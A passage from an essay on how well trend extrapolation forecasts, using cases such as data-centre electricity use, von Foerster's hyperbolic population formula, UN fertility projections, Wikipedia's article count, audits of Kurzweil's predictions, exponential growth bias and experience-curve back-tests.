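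Connected World's *Did the Predictions Come True?* reports only 13 to 14 billion connected devices in 2022, which would make Evans's forecast for 2020 almost four times too high even with two extra years. But counts that low usually leave out phones and computers, which Evans had included. Cisco later counted 18.4 billion devices of all kinds in 2018 and projected 29.3 billion for 2023. Those figures imply about 22 billion in 2020, so the forecast was about 2.3 times too high by Cisco's own broader count. Connected World complains that analysts often change the wording of a prediction after it fails, for instance from "connected" to "interconnected" devices.

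### Computing's share of electricity

During the internet boom, the energy consultant Mark Mills and the lawyer Peter Huber estimated in a famous Forbes article, *Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming* (1999), that computers of all kinds used 13% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

Koomey led a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that checked these figures. Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what Koomey's group found. The laboratory later estimated that making and running office computers and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity.

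As with Kurzweil's solar forecast, much of the error was in the starting point. The predicted rise from 13% to 50% was a 3.8-fold increase, and the same increase from 3% would have given less than 12%. The predicted growth was also too high. In 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity and home and office computers used a few percent more, so the total was still far below half. American electricity sales grew by less than 1% a year between 1999 and 2009, so computers created no great need for more coal.

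Later forecasts started from better data but still overestimated growth. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, about twice as much as in 2000, and projected more than 100 TWh for 2011 if recent trends continued. Actual use was around 70 TWh and stayed near that level for several years. Operators replaced many half-idle servers with fewer, busier ones and wasted less power on cooling. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres had done 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, with only 6% more electricity.

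The trend changed again as companies bought large numbers of energy-intensive chips for AI. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2024 that American data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. Extending the flat trend of the 2010s would have missed this growth.

Unlike Mills and Huber's projection, the laboratory's multiplies estimates of how many servers and chips companies will install by the power each one draws, then adds the electricity for cooling. It covers only five years, but the top of its range is almost twice the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how many AI chips manufacturers will ship or how heavily operators will run them.

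Utilities' forecasts are easier to inflate because they depend partly on requests from data centre developers, who may ask several utilities to supply the same project. In November 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies reported that utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW over five years, up from about 24 GW in their forecasts three years earlier. Utilities attributed about 90 GW of that growth to data centres. Market analysts, working from the equipment that developers were likely to install, expected data centres to add about 65 GW.

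## What early data can reveal about the shape of a curve

Forecasters who expect growth to slow can estimate its ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the data instead of an exponential. The curve's formula shows why early estimates of it are so unreliable.

The usual S-curve formula dates from 1838, when the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed it for populations with limited resources. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), in *Global population*, give a version equivalent to

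N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Here N₀ is the starting level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while the quantity is far below the ceiling. At any level N, the growth rate is r × (1 − N/K). A quantity at 5% of its ceiling therefore grows 5% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and one at half its ceiling grows half as fast.

The table compares exponential growth from a starting level of 1 with two S-curves that have the same r.

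| Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When exponential growth would have reached 5, the S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are less than 4% apart, so small counting errors would hide the gap. Even perfect counts might not help much, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate. Lowering that rate from 40% a year to 39% reduces the level at this point about as much as lowering the ceiling from 1,000 to 100. When exponential growth would have reached 100, the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lower one is already halfway to its ceiling.

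Early data set a minimum for the ceiling. If growth has slowed by at most 10%, then by the formula the ceiling is at least ten times the current level. It could also be a thousand times the current level, or there could be no ceiling.

### How far off fitted ceilings can be

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the fitted ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. The halfway point is the inflection point, where yearly gains stop rising, so a forecaster has to wait until then to get this much precision.

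Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports this bias in all fitting programs and corrects for it by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

The simulations used data from S-curves with fixed ceilings, but real ceilings can move. In 1920 the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve levelled off at 197 million people, about twice the 1910 population, so the data covered nearly half the way to the ceiling. In 1950 the curve was still within about 2% of the census count. But the population passed 197 million in the late 1960s, after a baby boom, and immigration later increased. By 2020 the country had 331 million people, two-thirds more than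 the curve's ceiling.

The forecaster also has to decide which quantity has a ceiling. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first curve implied that quarterly revenue would level off, and the second that it would fall once the company had earned half of its lifetime total. He favoured the second and thought Microsoft might already be at the halfway point. Its annual revenue instead rose from $51 billion in 2007 to $282 billion in 2025, or about 3.5-fold after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft became "a different species". Its move into cloud computing might count, but such a broad exception makes the forecast very hard to test.

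### A formula that reached infinity in 2026

Some quantities speed up instead of slowing down. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Growth is hyperbolic, so the population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The next doubling would take about 33 years from 1960, but about five years from 2016.

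Verhulst's formula treats people as competitors for limited resources, so growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people also communicate and cooperate, which lets a larger population find better ways to feed and protect itself. More people would develop more technology, which would support more people. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, the number of people added each year is proportional to the population squared:

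dN/dt = N² / C, which gives N = C / (t₀ − t)

Here C is a constant and t₀ is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. The researchers estimated the exponent from 24 population figures covering the time of Christ to 1958, rather than assuming it was exactly 1. The fitted curve was typically within about 7% of those figures.

They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Much of this improvement comes from the later rulers being closer to the date. As a share of the time remaining, the error was about a quarter for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and 13% for Napoleon. The formula also gave absurd results far outside its data. The researchers noted that it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten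 times the age of the universe.

The exact day was partly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error margin of five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster wanted to draw attention to accelerating growth and did not really expect an infinite population. He proposed measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The date was therefore a conditional projection, but the paper also forecast, with "considerable confidence", that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

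### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures for 1960 to 1987 and for 2011 come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
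| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.94 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 1.15 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 |

Two checks in *Science* supported the formula. In 1975 James Serrin found that doomsday was on target. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby followed in 1987 with a letter titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists both).

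By 1987, however, the population had been growing more slowly than the formula required for more than a decade. Between 1960 and 1974 it grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7% a year, while the formula required 2.2%. The lead built up before 1974 kept the actual population above the formula's prediction until about 1994, so comparing totals hid the slowdown. Stark's check on his Mormon projection had the same weakness.

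This also explains why people date the formula's failure differently. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compares levels and finds the formula was right until the 1990s. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska analyse the growth rate and put the change near 1970.

Demographers who worked from assumptions about births and deaths did better than the formula. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was 3% too high, compared with 15% for the formula.

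World fertility fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today. Food production and medicine kept improving, so von Foerster may still have been right in the first half of his argument, that more people develop more technology. But people no longer responded to better living conditions by having larger families. There was no sign of this in the 24 population figures, because births and deaths were not listed separately.

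Population totals cannot show why growth slowed, either. *Footprints to singularity* (Bystroff, 2021) fits an accelerating curve to data up to 1970 and attributes the later shortfall to ecosystem damage that reduced the number of people the Earth could support. The model matches the recent totals, but if a shortage of resources had caused the slowdown, death rates should have risen. Instead, life expectancy rose by more than twenty years after 1960 while births fell.

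### Refitting the hyperbola

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the formula with data up to 2023. He plotted the inverse of the population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line to zero if growth is hyperbolic. A departure from hyperbolic growth bends this line, just as a departure from exponential growth bends the line on a logarithmic scale. He found that von Foerster's kind of hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, rather than for two thousand years, and that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030. After 2000 the line bends away from zero.

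The date at which the curve reaches infinity is much less certain than this agreement between 2026 and 2030 suggests. Yakovenko describes how two other researchers assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a decent fit to data up to 2000 with each, by adjusting the exponent between 0.88 and 1.14. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska used a different formula for the period since 1700 and got a date of 2216.

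Yakovenko then modified his formula to include the bend. In the new version, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. It fits the past three centuries well, but the decline comes from his choice of a formula that is symmetrical around the peak. That decline would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year. Births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, and at that pace the population passed his projected peak around the end of 2025.

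### Expecting fertility to level off

Population forecasters have also expected growth to stop too soon. Frejka's *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (1973) described a middle path on which the world's population would level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The population will probably pass that number around 2028.

Fertility is trending downwards, so forecasters who expect the trend to end too early predict too many births. Astral Codex Ten shows successive United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. In each one, the decline slows soon after the projection begins, while the actual rate keeps falling. The chart looks much like the one of the International Energy Agency's solar outlooks.

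The flattening came from an assumption about where the decline would stop. For decades, the UN's central projections assumed that fertility in every country would settle near 2.1 children per woman, roughly the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the one before. This seemed a natural place to stop, although couples do not choose how many children to have in order to keep the population stable. In 2002 the UN lowered the figure to 1.85, and fertility in many countries has since fallen far below that too. In South Korea it reached 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly in 2024.

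Assuming constant fertility would have been less accurate. Discover's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* reported a UN calculation that the world would have 11 billion people in 2025 if fertility stayed at its 1990 level. The actual population was about 8.2 billion, so this projection was a third too high. The UN correctly expected fertility to keep falling in most countries but misjudged how far.

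In a paper published in August 2026, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague find that fertility is still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear signs of levelling off for good in any of them. They expect world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. The UN's 2024 projection puts the peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN's past errors make the lower figure more plausible, but that figure relies on continued decline and will be too low if fertility soon stabilises or recovers.

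### Wikipedia's two failed curves

The English-language Wikipedia had about 189,000 articles at the start of 2004, 439,000 a year later and 895,000 at the start of 2006. If the number had kept doubling every year, it would have reached 14.3 million by the start of 2010. The actual number was 3.1 million, so the exponential projection was 4.6 times too high.

The number of new articles per month on English Wikipedia peaked around 2006 and then declined. Wikipedia's editors fitted S-curves with ceilings of roughly 3 to 4 million articles, and a related curve that slows more gradually and levels off at about 4.4 million. The editors had better data than early forecasters usually do, because the article count was almost exact and growth had clearly passed its fastest point. But Wikipedia passed the highest of these ceilings around the start of 2014, and passed 7 million articles in 2025.

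The standard S-curve is symmetrical, so growth slows after the inflection point as quickly as it sped up before it. Fitted to a rapid rise, it therefore projects an equally rapid slowdown. Wikipedia's growth peaked after about five years but has taken two decades to decline, and the site still gained nearly 190,000 articles a year in the early 2020s.

The number of Wikipedia articles also had no fixed ceiling. Editors had written about most of the obvious subjects by 2007, and the number of active editors stopped growing that year. But thousands of volunteers remained, and there were new films, elections and athletes to write about every year. As with the Mormon church after 1990, growth changed from exponential to closer to linear. A forecaster who considered only an exponential and an S-curve would have missed this possibility.

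### What knowledge of the process adds

Curve fitting can show that a growth rate has changed and rule out ceilings close to the current level, but it cannot identify a distant ceiling or show whether the process that produced the data will continue. Several formulas that give very different forecasts usually fit the same past data, and a closer fit is weak evidence for a formula if the forecaster chose it after seeing the data.

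Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version of this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s / (T + s) of ending within the next s years. If hyperbolic population growth began in 1700, it had lasted 260 years by 1960, and the rule gives a 5% chance that it would end within the next 15 years, as it did. Von Foerster's starting date, the time of Christ, gives less than 1%. One unlikely outcome does not refute the rule, but its estimate depends heavily on when the trend began, and researchers still disagree about that.

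Forecasters who understand the process behind a curve can estimate its ceiling before growth slows. In an epidemic, they can estimate how many people each patient infects, how quickly patients recover and how many others are still susceptible. From these they can calculate roughly when new cases will peak, even while the case count still looks exponential. The calculation can go wrong if people change their behaviour, but it uses information that the case count does not contain.

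A forecaster in 1960 with some knowledge of human reproduction could also have said that von Foerster's formula would fail by about 2002. Even in the fastest-growing countries, births have rarely exceeded deaths by more than about 4% of the population a year. The formula required the whole world to grow at that rate by 2002, and faster every year after that. To predict that growth would fall behind the formula in the mid-1970s, the forecaster would have needed to know how many children people would want.

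## Audits of forecasters and experiments on how people extend a curve

The main audits of old forecasts have found that about half or more were wrong. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster to rely on exponential progress, usually overestimated it. Yet when psychologists ask people to extend an exponential curve by eye, most put it far too low.

### Growth markets and *The Year 2000*

In 1986 the marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed about 90 forecasts of fast-growing markets printed in *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1960 and 1979. They counted a forecast as a success if the market had grown roughly as predicted, and just over half had failed. Schnaars and Berenson thought forecasters were often too impressed by a new technology to ask whether customers would find it worth the price.

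Their sample was much more likely to include forecasts that were too high than growth that nobody expected, because it came from magazines, which write about markets that somebody expects to boom.

In *The Year 2000*, the 1967 Hudson Institute report that expected giant supersonic jets by 2000, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

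The experts gave their highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were good, compared with fewer than half in other fields. He linked this to the long, steady improvement in computer and network components.

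This is evidence that sustained exponential trends make forecasting easier, but most of these forecasts did not depend on the exact growth rate. Businesses would probably have been using computers everywhere by 2000 even if transistor counts per chip had doubled every three years instead of every two.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, at odds that implied probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first list more likely than that. Muehlhauser considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but concluded that they were hugely overconfident. He also pointed out that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell whether 45% was a poor or a good result.

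### Trends compared with other methods

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for Open Philanthropy, compared methods of forecasting ten or more years ahead. Mullins found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened and the predicted date was off by at most 30% of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

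| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Quantitative trend analysis did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion, but its lead over models and qualitative trends could easily be due to chance.

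Even the significant differences may be due more to the documents than to the methods. The quantitative forecasts came from only three documents. In one, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 68% of the forecasts succeeded. In the other two, 19 of 50 did, or 38%, the same rate as for models. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, which included some very odd ones, such as that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

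Mullins also concluded that every method beats guessing, but the evidence does not support this for expert opinion. A random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time, and the experts succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed some extreme errors. The difference is not statistically significant, which Mullins treated as proof that experts do better. Trends, models and scenarios did clearly beat the random guess, though this is a weak test of a forecasting method.

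Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts, partly because the permitted error grows with the forecast period. A 30-year forecast could be nine years early or late and still count as a success, and a quantity growing at 7% a year nearly doubles in nine years.

The audit found no general tendency to predict events too early or too late, but this result covers only the 236 events that eventually happened and leaves out the other 187 forecasts. Two-thirds of the expert forecasts had not come true. The experts look too cautious if they are judged only by the remaining third, which came true about six years earlier than predicted, on average.

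The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation works only while the forces behind a trend persist. Mullins sorted forecasts by method and subject, not by whether the forecaster had examined those forces. The audit therefore shows how accurate trend forecasts are on average but does little to help readers choose which trends to trust.

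### Kurzweil's grades, from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil argues that information technologies improve exponentially regardless of wars and recessions, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. He has used this "law of accelerating returns" to make hundreds of predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions about 2009 in his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", 86% in total. He rated 17 as partially correct and only three as wrong.

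For an independent check, Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, rated them more harshly. Later, 34 volunteers graded the book's predictions about 2019 in the same way. A software engineer graded a Wikipedia list of predictions from several of Kurzweil's books and accepted only 4 of 59.

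| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 later volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Software engineer | 59 with various dates | 7% | 93% |

The 86% and 7% figures cover different sets of predictions, which explains part of the gap. Wikipedia's editors probably picked the more striking predictions, while the book also contained safe ones. For example, after predicting "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, Kurzweil added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true.

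However, Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil graded the same book's predictions for the same year, so the choice of list cannot explain much of the gap between their grades. Kurzweil was more lenient about dates. He counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was likely to come true within the next couple of years, because the book had made predictions by decade. He had also bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. He wrote that if one passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be essentially correct.

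When growth is fast, a small error in the date can mean a large error in the level. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, by 2009. In 2010, he defended this prediction by pointing out that IBM would have one running in 2012. But by his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one operating in 2010. Leniency about dates also fits poorly with his reason for forecasting. He says most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he began studying trends to time his own projects.

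Kurzweil also interpreted his predictions generously. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and graded this as correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. His examples included jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He rated a prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies as essentially correct, partly because he counted each processor core as a computer.

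Graders also disagree about predictions with several parts. When Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself, he found five true to some extent. A reader who reviewed his grading put the share at 10–20%, mainly because the reader required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong gave some credit if most of it was.

The results also depend on how the grades are combined. In the exercise for 2019, 12% of individual ratings were "true" and about half were "false". Averaging the ratings for each prediction and rounding to the nearest grade makes only 3 of the 105 predictions true and 32 false. Averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so clear successes and clear failures look rarer.

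The true figure could therefore be anywhere from under 10% to over 40%, depending on the grading rules, but no independent group of graders came close to 86%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own accuracy. He argued that even 30% was much better than chance for such specific predictions, though he could not say what chance would have produced. Kurzweil had some impressive successes. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

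Other futurists also grade themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7% gave other well-known futurists similar scores, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. He found that people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, made better forecasts. But he chose them from memory because their forecasts had been good, so the comparison doesn't measure how often industry experts are right. A high score can also come from choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic.

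### A straight line treated as an exponential

Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy is one of his clearest failures. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he called rising life expectancy "another one of those exponential trends". He wrote that it had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and almost half a year a year by 2001. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that from then on people's expected date of death would move away faster than they aged.

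American life expectancy rose from about 77 years in 2001 to 78.7 in 2011, or roughly two months a year, while Kurzweil's forecast required a rise of more than twelve months a year.

As with his solar forecast, he started from a figure that was too high. He put the annual rise in life expectancy at almost half a year, but around 2001 it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He also assumed that the gains would keep getting larger. They had grown since the eighteenth century largely because far fewer children were dying. Saving a newborn can add more than 70 years to a life, but once nearly all children survive, further gains must come mostly from older people, who have fewer years left to gain.

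In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest female life expectancy in any country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. The trend was steady but linear, so the percentage growth rate fell as life expectancy rose. Three months is 0.6% of 45 years but only 0.3% of 85 years. A plot of the yearly gains would have shown that they were not increasing.

Other forecasters underestimated how far life expectancy would rise. Oeppen and Vaupel collected expert estimates of the maximum possible life expectancy and found that some country had typically passed each limit within about five years of its publication. Extending the straight-line trend would have been more accurate than these limits or Kurzweil's predicted acceleration.

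By 2010 Kurzweil described past medical progress as "linear, not exponential". He still expected exponential progress from then on, because he thought medicine was becoming an information technology. In 2016 he expected that by about 2029 life expectancy would start rising by a year every year. That date was 18 years later than the one he had predicted 15 years earlier.

### Extending a curve by eye

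Kurzweil argued in 2001 that most people underestimate future progress because they take an "intuitive linear view", assuming that the current pace of change will continue. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria had found something similar in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same growth rate, multiplying by about 2.7 a year, the index would reach roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, two-thirds of participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not improve their estimates.

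Researchers now call this exponential growth bias, and it also affects how people handle money. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied a 1983 survey that asked Americans about borrowing $1,000 for furniture and repaying it in twelve monthly instalments. Respondents guessed the total repayment and then the interest rate it implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, rather than the 20% that seems obvious, because the borrower repays the loan gradually and owes only about half of it on average. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate, and households with a larger bias tended to borrow more and save less.

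During the COVID-19 pandemic, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed people in several countries some weeks of real case counts and asked them to predict the number of cases some weeks later (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). The predictions were too low, especially in countries where the outbreak was more advanced. Showing the past data as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. In the United States, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that correcting the bias increased support for social distancing.

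### When guessing low is sensible

In most laboratory experiments, the experimenter's formula determines the correct answer, so anyone who expects growth to slow is wrong by definition. Outside the laboratory, growth often does slow, and the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers suggested in 2013 that people have learned to expect this. They tested three explanations for trend damping, the habit of flattening a trend when forecasting it.

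Harvey and Reimers found that people made shallow trends steeper. This contradicts the simplest explanation of why people flatten trends, which is that they start from the last data point and do not move far enough from it. If that were the reason, they should flatten every trend. The pattern remained when each person saw only one curve, so the researchers ruled out the influence of other curves seen in the same session. They concluded that people adjust what they see towards the growth rates common in everyday life.

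This habit is reasonable if unusually steep trends tend to slow down, and statisticians sometimes damp trends for the same reason. The Mormon church gained 3.1 million members in the 1980s. Adding the same number each decade gives 17.1 million members in 2020, only about 3% above the actual figure, whereas continuing the percentage growth rate gave 36.4 million. The habit works badly for a trend that stays steep. Adding 99 GW of solar capacity every year after 2017 gives about 1,200 GW in 2025, well under half the actual total.

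People who extend a curve by eye underestimate how much something will grow at a constant rate. Advocates avoid that mistake by using a formula, but they cannot determine from it whether the rate will stay constant. Kurzweil was right that people intuitively misjudge compounding, which gave him a reason to distrust linear forecasts in general but no evidence that life expectancy was growing exponentially.

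Knowing about exponential growth bias can make an advocate's forecasts worse. A doubter may have a good reason to expect growth to slow, such as how few Catholics were voting for the German Social Democrats, and an advocate can dismiss this as a failure to understand exponentials. Advocates also tend to choose trends that have recently grown unusually fast, because those impress them. Trend damping would partly correct for that choice, but a formula fitted to the fastest years projects their full growth rate forward.

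## Back-tests of trend extrapolation on many technologies

Back-tests avoid much of the bias that comes from relying on remembered cases, because they keep every forecast, including those made just before a trend broke. But the analyst still chooses which technologies to test, and that choice can bring some of the bias back.

### Time or production

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They back-tested six formulas on these data.

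One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was the experience curve, or Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936:

cost = a × Z^(−b)

Here Z is cumulative production (everything made so far), and a and b are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate b at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23%.

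The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the formula. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Moore's law and the experience curve performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so doublings came at regular intervals. Cumulative production is smoother than yearly production, since one bad year barely changes the total. The database therefore contains few cases that could show which formula is right when production growth changes. On the solar experience curve, cost falls by 11% a year if cumulative production grows by 37% a year, but by less than 4% a year if it grows by 10%, whereas Moore's law gives the same fall in both cases.

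The experience curve does not prove that production makes things cheaper. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices can also increase sales, and that research and economies of scale also affect prices. Forecasters also have to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on how much manufacturers learn from those making other designs or working in other regions.

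### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond used the time-based formula and calculated how large its errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and μ is the drift. Each shock has a permanent effect on costs, whereas costs that followed a fixed trend line would return to it after an unusual year. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average past rate of change. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record.

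Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the past average is only an estimate of the true drift. For a forecast τ years ahead, from a record of m yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which accumulates with each year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, is as long as the historical record, m. When the horizon is four times as long as the record, the drift error contributes four times as much as the shocks.

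Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. They added a parameter for this pattern and chose its value to match the observed errors, so the model's fit to the overall size of the errors is not an independent test. But a single value closely matched how the errors grew at nearly every forecast horizon, for technologies as different as milk and computer memory, which is good evidence for the model.

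Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because old data should have made the forecasts worse if the rates had changed often. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the steepest trends are usually the hardest to extend accurately. The standard deviation of these shocks was about 24% a year for transistors and 2% for milk.

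The table applies their extended formula to a technology as volatile as solar panels. A value of 10 means the 95% range runs from a tenth of the central forecast to ten times that forecast.

| Yearly changes in the record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 47 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 21 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 10 |

A five-year record gives little information about costs 20 years later, even if the data fit a straight line. The table also makes short records look more reliable than they are, because it is calculated as if the forecaster knew how volatile the technology is, and five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of that volatility.

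### A worked solar forecast

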